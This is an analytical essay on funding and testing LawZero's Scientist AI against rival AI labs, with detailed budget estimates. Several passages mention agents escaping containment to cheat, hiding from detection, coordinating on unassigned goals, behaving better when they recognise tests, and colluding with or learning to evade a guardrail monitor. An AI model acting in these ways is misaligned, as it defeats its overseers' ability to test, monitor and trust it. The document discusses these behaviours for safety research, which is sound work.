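Benchmark scores can also be hard to interpret. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's early experiments had found that most open models "cheat on the benchmarks", and that their scores fell after a little fine-tuning on anything. The likely reason is that the developers had fitted the models too closely to those tests, and further training disturbed what the models had learned about them. A lower score after Scientist AI fine-tuning could therefore mean that the model had lost real ability or only its special preparation for the test.

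LawZero could separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of further training on the text by fine-tuning a second copy on the same text with the ordinary objective. Suppose a model scored 80 at first, 74 after Scientist AI fine-tuning and 75 after ordinary fine-tuning. The new objective would account for about one point of the six-point loss. Testing the models on questions that no developer had seen would also help.

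The benchmark problem is the only experimental finding Bengio mentioned in the interview, and LawZero does not appear to have published results from either experiment since. The theory paper of July 2026 contains no experiments and leaves empirical validation to future work. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Scientist AI as a system under construction. The delay matters because some critics think frontier models are advancing too fast for Scientist AI to arrive in time, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026). Running a series of increasingly large experiments also takes longer than a single run, even if they all succeed.

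### Testing small models for deception

Even excellent results from small models would leave serious doubt about safety, because the worst failures may appear only in large, capable agents. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. A model with a few billion parameters may be unable to plan anything so elaborate. If an ordinary small model never attempts such behaviour, its absence in a small Scientist AI is no evidence that the new design prevents it.

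Capability is easier to study in small models than strategic deception is, because capability affects every prediction. A slight improvement in judging statements is measurable over millions of examples, and researchers can track it from one model size to the next. Strategic deception may be absent at five successive sizes and appear at the sixth, in which case a scaling law fitted to the first five would fail to predict it.

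LawZero can test for failures that small models already have. Ordinary models flatter users, express too much confidence and repeat prejudices common in their training text. Bengio concedes that they mostly reject fringe beliefs such as a flat Earth, but thinks they absorb errors that most people share. If a small Scientist AI resisted such errors better than an ordinary model of the same size, that would support the claim that it had learned to distinguish what people say from what is true. The result would be only indirect evidence about deliberate deception.

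Bengio and colleagues also reply on theoretical grounds that dangerous behaviour comes from training that rewards it, directly or indirectly, and that size makes such behaviour more effective but does not originally cause it. Their theorem applies to networks of any size if its assumptions hold. Small experiments would then check those assumptions, and the theorem would cover untested large models.

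This reply holds only if its assumptions do, and experiments cannot fully confirm them. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points, grouping them by error and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none would only set an upper limit on how common they are. If LawZero examined 300 randomly chosen networks with a perfect test and found none dangerous, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% were dangerous. To lower that limit to one in a million, it would have to examine about three million.

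The strongest claims of safety therefore rest on an argument about how errors combine. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm only by misjudging 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But if a single blind spot, say for a certain style of manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of networks had it, the share would be 1%.

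Small experiments could help settle how often errors share a cause. LawZero could train a few dozen small Predictors, give each one thousands of questions about harm, and see whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated in particular subjects. Scattered mistakes would make the argument for rarity more believable, while concentrated ones would undermine it even if every Predictor had a good average score. The pattern might change in larger networks, which could have fewer blind spots or more systematic ones.

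The second experiment addresses the objection more directly, since a large existing model may already deceive its users. LawZero could measure how often it does so before and after fine-tuning. However, Bengio warns that the most advanced models recognise tests and behave better during them, so an improvement might mean either that the model had become honest or that it had become better at spotting the test. LawZero would need to also test the model in situations it takes for real use, and show that its honesty improves equally there.

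The guardrail is easier to test on a small budget than the full agent. Much of the dangerous behaviour the guardrail must recognise comes from other companies' models, so LawZero does not need to train a large agent to obtain examples. It could run a small Predictor on records of real incidents and harmless work, then count the harmful actions it would have blocked and the harmless ones it would have blocked by mistake. The agents in those records were not trying to get past this guardrail, so the test would overstate its success against an agent that had learned how it responds.

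## What other challengers have raised and spent

A promising small experiment helps a safety programme only if someone then funds a larger one. Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into companies that want to build general AI differently from Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly before those companies had published anything.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closest to being a safety programme with a frontier-sized budget. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing until they had built it.

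Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has confirmed that it raised $1 billion in its first round in September 2024 (SSI, 2025). *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports a further $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026, for a total of about $8 billion. That would pay for about 75 days of Anthropic's computing at third-quarter rates.

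The total raised by Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is uncertain because NVIDIA (2026) called its investment "substantial" without giving an amount. People who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg put the investment at $5 billion, according to *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, including Nvidia's share. But 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook for $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, which would bring the total to $12 billion. PitchBook may already have counted Nvidia's money, since the known earlier rounds come to only $3 billion.

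SSI has not disclosed its method. Sutskever has said only that the research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to 卜 in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. Experts who spoke to Globes believed that SSI had built a model that keeps learning after its release, changing its parameters as it reads a document. The Globes article also repeated a rumour of an August launch that never happened, so the speculation deserves little weight. Continual learning would not obviously make a model safer, because a model that changes after release may stop behaving as it did in tests.

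By 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether its design is safer, or even whether it is new. LawZero has far less money but has at least published a theorem that critics can challenge.

The timing of the rounds gives some idea of how much money SSI thought it needed. In July 2025, Sutskever told investors and staff, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." A year later SSI agreed to increase its computing tenfold with Nvidia's help, and Sutskever said it had "research that is worthy of scaling up". On this account, the research stage cost at most $3 billion and the next stage required considerably more. The research may have cost much less than that, but SSI doesn't publish its spending. Even at $2 million each, its roughly 50 employees would cost only $100 million a year,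 so most of the $3 billion must have been spent on computing or not spent at all.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and Globes expects SSI to spend much of Nvidia's money on Nvidia processors. The investment is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in the research than $5 billion from a fund that does not sell chips would be. But Nvidia says it obtained rare access to SSI's unpublished work before investing, so it may have had technical reasons that outsiders cannot see.

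### World models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). In March, AMI's *Official launch* (2026) announced $1.03 billion in funding and promised "controllable and safe" systems. Investors valued the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before their investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

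AMI is building world models, which predict how a situation will change and what each possible action would lead to. LeCun described one design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. One network compresses what the system observes into a summary, and another predicts the next summary after a given action. Because the summary can leave out detail, a system driving a car might predict that the vehicle ahead will brake without predicting how the leaves beside the road will move. To choose an action, the system uses the model to test many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result scores best on an objective written by its designers.

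The case for controllability depends on that objective. Designers could add a large penalty for moving quickly towards a person, and the system would apply it whenever it made a plan. In a language model, training spreads such a preference across billions of parameters, where it is hard to inspect or change. The penalty works only if the summary records that a person is there and the model predicts the movement correctly. If the designers write the objective badly, a better planner will exploit the mistake more effectively. Bengio's design gives the Predictor no goal, whereas AMI's would pursue goals that people wrote.

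Safety is only one of AMI's selling points. In a statement carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the company mentions "an emphasis on safety and reliability" after describing how its systems will predict and plan. A customer might buy the systems because they control a factory robot well, even if the safety argument turns out to be weak.

AMI could also draw on years of research that Meta had paid for. In 2025, Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2, a world model of about 1.2 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen before. AMI's $1.03 billion therefore pays to continue this line of work and does not include what Meta spent to start it.

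AMI had released no public model by October 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026). LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study at the end of that month. They say it shows that a small, well-trained model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026). This is encouraging for low-budget research on world models, but a model with a better picture of the world may still be unable to write software or do the other work that customers buy from Anthropic.

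LeCun raised roughly 30 times as much in AMI's first months as Bengio's LawZero has received from private donors. The two scientists have similar reputations, so the difference probably has more to do with what each could offer in return. AMI sold shares that may become valuable, while LawZero is a non-profit and could offer donors only the research. A safety programme run as a company might raise far more, but its investors would eventually want a product. Globes reports that some of SSI's investors are already pressing for signs of one, despite the founders' promise.

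David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver wants to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from the human text used to pretrain language models. AlphaZero, which Silver helped create, learned chess this way by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine who wins, so it could learn from the results of its own games without examples of human play.

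Few problems outside games have such clear rules for winning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Silver wrote with Richard Sutton in 2025, proposes using measurements from the world as rewards. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and the user's feedback would determine how much each measurement counts. This gives reinforcement learning an even larger role than it has today, and Bengio regards reinforcement learning as a main source of dangerous goals. Ineffable is therefore trying to build an alternative to the present paradigm that could be less safe by LawZero's standards.

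Ineffable had released no model or paper by October 2026. Its investors include Google, Nvidia and the British government's Sovereign AI fund, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. The size of the government's stake is unclear. Ineffable's funding round was about 14 times the budget of Safeguarded AI, which the government also funds.

### What delivered models cost

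Liquid AI, founded in 2023 by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has raised less than these companies but released more. It raised about $38 million that year and another $250 million in December 2024, in a round led by the chipmaker AMD. Its founders were known for "liquid" neural networks, small networks inspired by a worm's nervous system, but the company's language models now differ somewhat from that design.

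Liquid AI's LFM2 models, released in 2025, replace most of the Transformer's attention layers with short convolutions. An attention layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. A short convolution combines each token only with its near neighbours. In the version with 1.2 billion parameters, ten of the 16 layers use convolutions and six use attention. The company chose this mixture after testing many combinations for quality and speed on phones and other small devices.

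LFM2 is still trained to predict the next token, then trained further on good answers. Liquid AI changed the network and kept the training method, whereas LawZero plans to do the reverse. Liquid AI trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens. By the formula for training compute, this took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly $140,000 of computing at $2.74 per H100-hour. A new network design for phones and laptops can evidently reach users with very little computing, but Liquid AI has not shown that the same design could compete with the largest models.

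Two companies that follow the dominant method more closely have raised larger sums. One of them, Thinking Machines Lab, was founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati and had raised more than $2 billion when it released Inkling in July 2026, 17 months after its founding. Inkling is a Transformer with 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026). The company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same H100 price, that would cost about $21 million, or around 1% of the money raised.

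In October, Inkling scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58. Reflection AI, which has raised about $4.6 billion, scored 30 with its first open model that month. FutureSearch reports that Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month to rent computing. LawZero's C$300 million commitment would cover that rent for about six weeks. Both companies are far behind even though they could copy a method that others had already tested. Neither has had long to improve its first release, but the results suggest that a few billion dollars may not be enough to reach the frontier.

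A closer comparison for LawZero's public funding is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells conventional language models to businesses. In December 2024, the Canadian government committed up to C$240 million (about US$171 million) to help Cohere buy computing in a new Canadian data centre built by the cloud company CoreWeave. If Cohere could have spent all of that at $2.74 per H100-hour, it would have had about 7,100 H100s for a year. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

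Even for Cohere, the public money only supplemented several times as much private capital. The company had already raised more than US$900 million from private investors, and it raised another US$500 million in August 2025. In March 2025 it released Command A, a model that businesses can run on just two chips, but the grant cannot be credited for that model. Cohere had a tested method and customers, and it chose to make efficient models for businesses instead of competing to make the most capable one. LawZero has a slightly larger public commitment, but it has no sales and still has to test its method.

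### What investors were paying for

The last column of the table compares each sum with LawZero's government commitment of about US$215 million.

| Developer | Money raised | Date | Departure from the dominant method | Delivered | Multiple of LawZero's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $8 billion | 2024 to 2026 | Undisclosed | Nothing public by November 2026 | 37 |
| AMI | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | Large: predicts summaries of the world and plans with them | No public model by October 2026 | 4.8 |
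| Ineffable | $1.1 billion | April 2026 | Large: learns from experience, without human text | No model or paper by October 2026 | 5.1 |
| Liquid AI | About $290 million | 2023 and 2024 | Moderate: new network, familiar training | Small models for phones and laptops | 1.3 |
| Thinking Machines | More than $2 billion | By July 2026 | Small | A large open model, well behind the leaders | More than 9 |
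| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | By October 2026 | Small | An open model, well behind the leaders | 21 |
| Cohere, public money only | Up to C$240 million | December 2024 | None | Computing for its business models | 0.8 |

AMI and Ineffable each raised about $1 billion, but the amounts depended on how much of the company the founders would sell and at what price, so they don't necessarily show what it costs to start a serious attempt at a new paradigm. AMI's investors received about 23% of the company. If the published valuations include the new money, Ineffable sold about 22% and SSI sold 20% in its first round. Selling around a fifth of a company is normal for an early investment. The founders may have raised $1 billion because investors thought their companies were worth $4 billion or $5 billion, and only then decided how to spend it.

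FutureSearch argues that investors in these companies are betting against superintelligence arriving soon, since the leading developers would probably build it first. This may be true of some investors, but there are other ways to profit. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025, and after SSI refused, Gross left to join Meta. An investor could expect a large company to pay well for a famous team even if its method failed. Nvidia and Google can also earn money by supplying the computing power. Investors could have any of these reasons without believing that $1 billion, or even $8 billion, is enough to replace the dominant method.

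FutureSearch's median forecast for a first frontier model is April 2031 for SSI, October 2036 for Ineffable and June 2039 for AMI. The ranges are wide, with SSI's running from November 2027 to July 2039. For companies that release models, the test is a top-five place on a recognised index, which could miss a world model that controls robots well but writes poorly. The forecasts are informed guesses about competitiveness and are weak evidence of whether the underlying ideas are sound.

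Famous founders who raise large rounds also get far more attention than companies that fade away. Vicarious, founded in California in 2010 to develop brain-inspired AI, raised roughly $250 million, slightly more than Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. Alphabet bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million, and its approach did not replace ordinary deep learning. Other failures will have ended as quiet acquisitions or abandoned projects inside large companies. Even a complete list of today's billion-dollar start-ups would therefore be a poor guide to the chance of success, particularly as SSI is the only company in the table founded mainly for safety.

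### How the Transformer spread

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design that now dominates AI. Most of the team worked at Google, and they trained their models on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The base model took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days, or 672 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the larger model would have cost about $1,300 to train.

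"Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer on translation, a task that Google already cared about and that other groups measured in the same way. From English to German, the larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, beating the best earlier systems by more than two points. Training it took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, an eighth of what a combination of Google's previous translation models had needed. Other developers could see that the new design performed better and took less compute to train, without having to accept a theory about where AI was heading.

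OpenAI and Google adopted the Transformer quickly. In June 2018, OpenAI used it in its first GPT model, which took a month to pretrain on eight chips. Google's BERT followed in October. Its larger version trained for four days on 64 chips, and within a year Google was using BERT in its search engine. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with more than 10,000 times as much compute as the larger 2017 Transformer. Nobody had needed to raise the cost of GPT-3 to test the Transformer, and by 2020 three years of successful models had given OpenAI good reason to pay for a model of that size.

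Mamba, a more recent alternative to attention, has spread in a similar way. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, two academic researchers, introduced it in December 2023 with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Training the largest on 300 billion tokens would cost about $10,000 at $2.74 per H100-hour. Four months later, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a much larger model that combined Mamba and Transformer layers, and Nvidia and IBM have since built similar hybrids. Mamba has not displaced the Transformer, but it reached large companies' products without a budget comparable to those of frontier developers.

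The small sums exclude what Google spent on the Transformer researchers' salaries, data and machines. Both designs were also easy to adopt because developers could keep their existing text and training objective. Scientist AI would require them to sort the text and train for a different objective. Its immediate benefits may also be harder to see, since no established test of honesty matters as much commercially as translation quality did to Google.

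This route is still more promising for LawZero than for SSI, whose secrecy prevents other developers from trying its ideas. LawZero can publish its method and let others repeat the experiments. Its best opportunity may be a result that companies already want for commercial reasons, such as fewer confident mistakes at the same training cost, or a guardrail that blocks more harmful actions without interrupting useful work more often. If the method only protected against a danger that developers did not expect to face soon, LawZero would have to rely on regulation, public money or developers' goodwill.

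## Estimates of the budget a competing paradigm would need

The budget a safety programme needs depends on what it must deliver before someone else takes over the funding. Producing evidence that persuades a frontier developer to adopt a new method might cost US$40 million to US$300 million. A guardrail good enough to deploy on existing models might cost US$50 million to US$1.2 billion. A full-scale rival to the best commercial models would cost at least US$2 billion and possibly more than US$25 billion. LawZero's government commitment, worth about US$215 million, falls within the first two ranges but far below the third.

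Bengio's estimates are less precise. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that LawZero would probably soon have hundreds of millions of dollars. He called this "peanuts" compared with the leading companies' budgets, but enough for a smaller-scale proof of concept meant to persuade others to provide more funding. He said a full-scale model trained from scratch would need "billions". He did not break down either figure. LawZero was negotiating with governments for about the amount he described as sufficient, so what he expected to raise may have influenced his lower estimate.

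### Persuading a frontier developer

The table estimates the cost of a lean and an ambitious proof of concept by adding up the costs of their parts, assuming that an H100 costs $2.74 an hour and each employee costs C$300,000 a year.

| Item | Lean version | Ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| Small models from scratch | Five runs of increasing size: $2 million | Ten runs with 10 billion parameters each: $17 million |
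| Sorting the training data | Once: $9 million | Three times: $26 million |
| Fine-tuning an open model of DeepSeek-V3's size | Ten attempts: $19 million | Twenty attempts: $38 million |
| A GPT-4-sized model from scratch | None | One, with experiments costing three times the final run: $152 million |
| Staff | 30 people for two years: $13 million | 100 people for three years: $64 million |
| Total | $43 million | $297 million |

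Bengio's figure of "hundreds of millions" is close to the cost of the ambitious version. The lean version would cost only slightly more than private donors have already given LawZero.

The GPT-4-sized model accounts for half of the larger total. LawZero would need it only if developers refused to draw conclusions from small models. Some probably would refuse, since the advantages of a new method can grow or vanish with scale. Neither version includes money for a failed design. If LawZero had to change its objective and repeat everything except the largest model, the ambitious version would cost up to $145 million more.

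### A guardrail that companies would deploy

A guardrail has to work reliably in someone else's product, so part of its budget goes on testing. A low estimate for LawZero is $50 million. Ten attempts at fine-tuning an open model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would cost $19 million in total, and employing 50 people for two years would cost $21 million. The remaining $10 million is a guess, and might pay for records of real incidents and for outside teams to attack the system.

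The cost rises steeply if the guardrail must be about as capable as the agent it monitors. Fine-tuning a model of Grok 4's size could take up to $290 million of computing. Experiments could cost three times that, bringing the total to almost $1.2 billion. If companies or regulators also required the mathematical guarantee, LawZero would have to train the guardrail from scratch, which would cost as much as training a full-scale model.

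Wiblin suggested that a Scientist AI guardrail might be good enough even if it were less intelligent than the agent it monitors, because LawZero would build it differently and it would be less likely to share the agent's hidden goals. Anthropic, by contrast, had been using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which makes little sense if the company does not trust the model. Bengio agreed completely. The argument holds for collusion between agent and monitor, but the monitor could still miss a harmful plan that it is too weak to understand.

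A guardrail also needs replacing as agents improve. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. A guardrail based on an open model would start with that lag and fall further behind during development. The $50 million is therefore better understood as the cost of a first version, with a similar amount needed every year or two.

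Running the guardrail may cost an adopting company more than LawZero spent developing it. Anthropic spent up to $3 billion on computing for customers in the first half of 2026, or up to $6 billion a year. A guardrail that added 10% to this would cost up to $600 million a year, nearly three times the total government commitment to LawZero. LawZero could therefore make adoption more likely by spending more to develop a smaller, faster guardrail.

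### The cost of a full-scale rival

A simple formula gives the budget for a full-scale model:

total = F × (1 + m) + S

The budget for a competing paradigm would cover the final training run, experiments and failed runs, and staff and data. If the final run cost $1 billion, and experiments and failed runs cost three times as much, the total would be $4 billion before staff and data.

A $1 billion training run is within the likely range for the largest runs of 2026. The multiple of 3, the top of Cottier and colleagues' range for familiar designs, is more favourable to the challenger. Z.ai's accounts imply a multiple of about 7, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies about 9, at which the same run would need $10 billion in total.

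If research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, as Cottier and colleagues estimated for earlier models, $4 billion of computing would imply a total of $5.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Staff may add less than this, because computing has grown much faster than the number of researchers.

The frontier will also have advanced by the time a challenger finishes. If frontier costs grow 2.5-fold a year, matching it two years from now will take 6.25 times as much money as it would today, or $25 billion excluding staff costs. This estimate depends heavily on the growth rate.

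| Yearly growth in frontier costs | Matching the frontier now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | $4 billion | $7 billion | $12 billion |
| 2.5-fold | $4 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| 3.5-fold | $4 billion | $14 billion | $49 billion |

The middle rate is close to the trend that Cottier and colleagues found up to 2023, and the highest is Epoch AI's current estimate for training costs. The lowest is an inference from the supply of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, so spending on new capacity has probably grown only about 1.7-fold a year. Developers can make their largest runs grow faster than that by devoting a bigger share of their chips to them, but not indefinitely.

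The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, by contrast, falls over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Over two years, that would cut the $4 billion eightfold, to $500 million. If chips also became cheaper at the usual rate, the figure would drop to about $225 million, almost exactly what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. So LawZero could conceivably train a model equal to today's best by the end of 2028. This assumes that savings found for ordinary training carry over to a new objective and that LawZero learns about them. The second assumption is doubtful because leading developers now publish so little.

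Such a model would have little commercial value by then. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of using AI at a given level of performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Customers who could buy today's best performance very cheaply in 2028, or download it, would have little reason to pay LawZero for it. The model would still be far more convincing evidence that the method works at a serious scale than anything in the ambitious proof of concept.

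### What public projects expected to pay

Published plans for public projects offer a rough check on these totals. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated that a European laboratory for trustworthy AI would cost €31.5 billion over three years, or about US$36 billion. The title refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together.

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
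|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A percentage of the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

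The energy line looks too high, because the stated assumptions give only about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total. More than three-quarters of the money would buy equipment and buildings that the laboratory would still own after three years. Juijn and colleagues point out the laboratory could rent these out if the research failed. The total is therefore closer to capital expenditure than to the $4 billion in the formula, which assumes the challenger rents its computing.

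Juijn and colleagues wanted this budget to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, but it would already be too small. 200,000 GB200s, each containing two B200 chips, equal about 920,000 H100s, while Anthropic alone was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The budget's yearly average of US$12 billion only equals the lowest estimate of Anthropic's annual spending on research compute at its rate in the first half of 2026.

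Juijn and colleagues wanted the laboratory to pursue between three and ten research programmes at once. Their examples included Safeguarded AI and "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, a description that fits cognitive emulation. An equal split would give each programme between €3 billion and €10 billion, which agrees with Bengio's "billions". But the programmes could take turns using the same chips, so a project with a single approach might cost more than an equal share.

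It would be cheaper to test many ideas at a small scale before scaling any of them up. Ten proofs of concept at US$200 million each would cost US$2 billion, half the price of one full-scale model in the formula. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. The 10% figure is illustrative, and approaches that share assumptions may well fail together.

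*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up report from the same think tank a few months later, repeated the estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion. It argued that DeepSeek had shown that the best-funded developer need not win, but still called for the full sum, to come from the EU, member countries and companies, with some income from licences and rented computing. Its reading of DeepSeek would support a much smaller first stage. Juijn and colleagues had argued against small efforts because inferior models attract few users, but this good objection to an underfunded product is a weak reason to reject an experiment.

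European politicians have promised sums of this order for computing. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion of EU funding for a partnership called InvestAI, according to Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025). That is almost two-thirds of the amount Juijn and colleagues wanted. Von der Leyen gave few further details and did not commit the money to a safer design.

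Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, made a much rougher estimate for the open agency architecture, the plan that preceded Safeguarded AI. As Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, people would use very capable language models to help write a formal model of the world, covering everything from chemistry to human society. Developers would then train an AI inside this world model and prove that its behaviour avoided catastrophe. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of the largest scientific projects in history but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost roughly US$5 billion to build.

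A reviewer of that post found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider, and wanted minimal prototypes first. Bengio raised a more basic objection, telling 80,000 Hours that defining harm in a formula is essentially impossible where people and society are involved, in which case no budget would be large enough. Kolly and Segerie also thought that the major developers would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and the income they gave up could easily exceed the cost of the research. Dalrymple later added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* calling that draft largely outdated. ARIA's £59 million is about 1.5% of the cost of the collider and pays for a much narrower project.

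### The objection that it will come too late

Critics argue that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Their best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

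The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that pace continues, the frontier will advance about as far during a safety programme that takes two years to produce a result as it used to in four years.

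The estimate could be well off. According to Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) extrapolates that AI may be less than a year from fully taking over its own improvement, but concedes that the estimates could be wrong.

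The acceleration also makes catching up harder in a way the budget formula leaves out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Much of the gain must therefore come from better methods and faster research. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could accelerate other developers. A rival with $25 billion could buy as much compute as Anthropic uses for a model and still get a worse result, because it would not know Anthropic's training methods.

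Bengio's practical reply is that LawZero's plan has an "anytime answer", meaning it will have something to offer at every stage. Under this plan, the first systems will be crude and may not satisfy the conditions of the safety proof, but later ones will have stronger guarantees if there is time to build them. The guardrail comes first partly because it might reduce the risk from existing agents while the work continues. This is a fair answer for the guardrail, but it helps less with the full agent, which LawZero cannot build without billions in outside funding.

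He also argues that the stakes justify trying even if success is unlikely, since he considers a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable. That supports funding the project but doesn't show how much to spend. Wiblin put the case for spending on conventional safety work instead. If patching the worst faults in current systems cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would reduce the risk four times as much as a perfect alternative that cut the remaining 10% to zero. Bengio answered that both can be pursued, and that his approach would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. That is plainly true at US$300 million, but at US$25 billion a rival model would compete with other safety work for money, staff and chips, and Wiblin's comparison would matter a great deal.

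Lateness also matters less for a programme that aims to persuade frontier developers, because a convinced developer could train a large model quickly. OpenAI has enough chips to repeat Grok 4's final training run in about six days if it used them all. Preparing the data and adapting the software would take longer, but the developer would not first have to spend years raising money, hiring staff and building data centres.

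### AI as a cheap researcher

The same acceleration might let a small challenger use AI for work it would otherwise have to hire people to do, but using AI as heavily as OpenAI does is expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days that is $600,000, nearly three times what an employee of LawZero might cost. At that rate, a year of AI use would cost $18 million for 30 researchers and $120 million for 200. The larger sum would exhaust LawZero's government commitment in less than two years, even if none of the money went to salaries.

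The heaviest users at OpenAI use as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Use is also rising very quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values it at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. OpenAI pays less than that for its own models, but LawZero would have to pay something close to it. The price of a given level of ability is falling, so LawZero could buy October's level of help for much less in a year or two, though by then frontier developers would be using better systems and probably more of them.

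OpenAI's agents do some research work much better than others. Udinmwen reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at three-quarters of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models. LawZero needs a lot of routine checking and programming, and help with this work could shorten the project by months. However, OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

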